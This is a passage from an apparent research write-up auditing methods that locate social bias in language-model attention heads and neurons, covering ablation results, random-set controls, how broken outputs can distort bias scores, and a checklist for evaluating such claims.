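| Direct answer | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | 0.725 |

For all four prompts, the score was more closely related to unfairness than to length. Alam had predicted that the heads would track length but rejected that explanation, mainly on the evidence that length explained only 1 percent of the variation in scores for the short answers. By itself, this is weak evidence, because those answers averaged ten tokens and hardly varied in length. The correlation for step-by-step answers is also unreliable, because a length limit cut off some of them.

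A comparison between the prompts is more convincing. After adjusting for other variables, the scores were high for both the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384), but low for detailed explanations (about 165). Heads that responded only to length would not produce this pattern.

The choice of prompt explained 64 percent of the variation in scores, more than length and unfairness together (52 percent). The wording, the position of the instruction and the answer format all changed together, so the experiment can't show which property was responsible.

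It also can't show that the heads respond to bias. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the unfairness label matched whether the answer named a group. The labelling rule calls an answer unfair only if it names a group, and short refusals such as "not determined by gender" usually name none. A head that merely responds to the word "women" could therefore look like a bias head. Alam points out that methods that change only the group word have a similar problem. The paired prompts in *Fairness Pruning* are an example.

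The original description also doesn't specify how to define the reference direction, so Alam tested two interpretations, which selected mostly different heads. Alam then removed each set of heads and asked 80 new questions. On Qwen, removing one set raised unfairness by 1 percentage point, and removing the other raised it by 11 points. On Llama, removing one set raised unfairness by 9 points. Removing the other appeared to reduce it by 13 points, but Alam excluded that result because almost a third of the answers were impossible to classify.

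None of the sets of heads that the method selected reduced unfairness in a usable test, but some random sets did. On each model, Alam removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected heads. On Qwen, three of the nine usable random sets changed more answers from unfair to fair than from fair to unfair, and the change was statistically significant for two of them. The strongest changed nine answers from unfair to fair and none from fair to unfair. Across the usable random sets, the unfairness rate ranged from 64 to 100 percent on Qwen (76 percent before any removal) and from 60 to 89 percent on Llama (71 percent before any removal). Comparing the selected heads with only one random set could therefore have made them look either useful or harmful.

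Han and colleagues also reported that bias was concentrated in late layers, but Alam's audit found no such concentration in any of eight combinations of model, reading and labelling rule. A positive control produced a clear effect on both models, so the pipeline can detect effects of that size.

The audit covers only two models of similar size, both compressed to 4-bit precision, and selects heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original study. Alam alone checked the labels, and the labelling rule agreed with those judgements 87 percent of the time. Alam also didn't check the rebuilt method against the original code, so a third interpretation of the method might select better heads. The results are good reason to doubt this way of selecting heads, but some attention heads could still carry bias.

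### How broken text can count as fair

Removing heads or neurons can make a model write nonsense, and a bias measure may count nonsense as fair because it doesn't pick a group. In one of Alam's tests, Qwen gave 98 unfair answers and 2 fair ones to 100 questions. With one random set of heads removed, it gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 that the labelling rule couldn't classify. Many answers contained errors such as "the the". If the 18 count as not unfair, the share of unfair answers seems to fall from 98 to 80 percent. If they are excluded, the share is still 98 percent (80 of 82).

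Leaving out unclassifiable answers can still produce a misleading rate of unfair ones. In the excluded Llama result, 25 of 80 answers were unclassifiable and 32 of the other 55 (58 percent) were unfair, down from 71 percent before the heads were removed. But if all 25 unclassifiable answers would otherwise have been unfair, the rate would have been 57 out of 80, which is also 71 percent. The apparent improvement could therefore be due to which answers became unclassifiable. For this reason, Alam excludes any result with more than 20 percent unclassifiable answers.

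A multiple-choice test can also reward a damaged model. Gamboa and colleagues used questions about two people that don't contain enough information for an answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score is

$$s = (1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1\right)$$

where $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that choose one of the two people and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of those that follow the stereotype. A model that guesses at random will follow the stereotype in about half of them, so its score is close to 0, the same as for an unbiased model.

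Silencing the selected neurons lowered Llama's bias score from 0.47 to 0.07, but also lowered its accuracy on general knowledge questions from 53 to 43 percent. The result for Olmo is better evidence of an effect specific to bias, because bias fell by 26 percent and accuracy by only 1.5 points. Silencing neurons chosen by a second method reduced bias by 1 to 20 percent, depending on the model. A comparison with silencing random neurons would help show how much of the larger reductions came from general damage to the model.

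### Checks for a claim about location

Alam recommends several checks for methods that select attention heads. Most of them also apply to layers, neurons and edges, and the other studies suggest a few more. Before relying on a claim that a bias is in a particular place, an auditor should look for the following:

- The claim names the token and the output score as well as the layer, and says whether the score distinguishes an increase in bias from a decrease.
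- The location stays roughly the same when the researchers reword the prompts or change a detail that the method leaves open.
- An experiment separates bias from other explanations, such as length or the presence of a group word. A correlation can reveal a possible confusion but can't settle which explanation is right.
- The researchers compare the selected components with at least ten random sets of the same size from the same layers, and report the full range of results.
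- The same intervention at other depths works less well. Otherwise, its success says little about where the bias arises.
- The researchers count broken outputs, explain how the bias measure treats them and test the model's general abilities after the change.
- The final test uses a different measure of bias from the one that selected the components. DiffHeads uses the same fair and unfair labels for both, so a flaw in the labels can affect the selection and the test in the same way.
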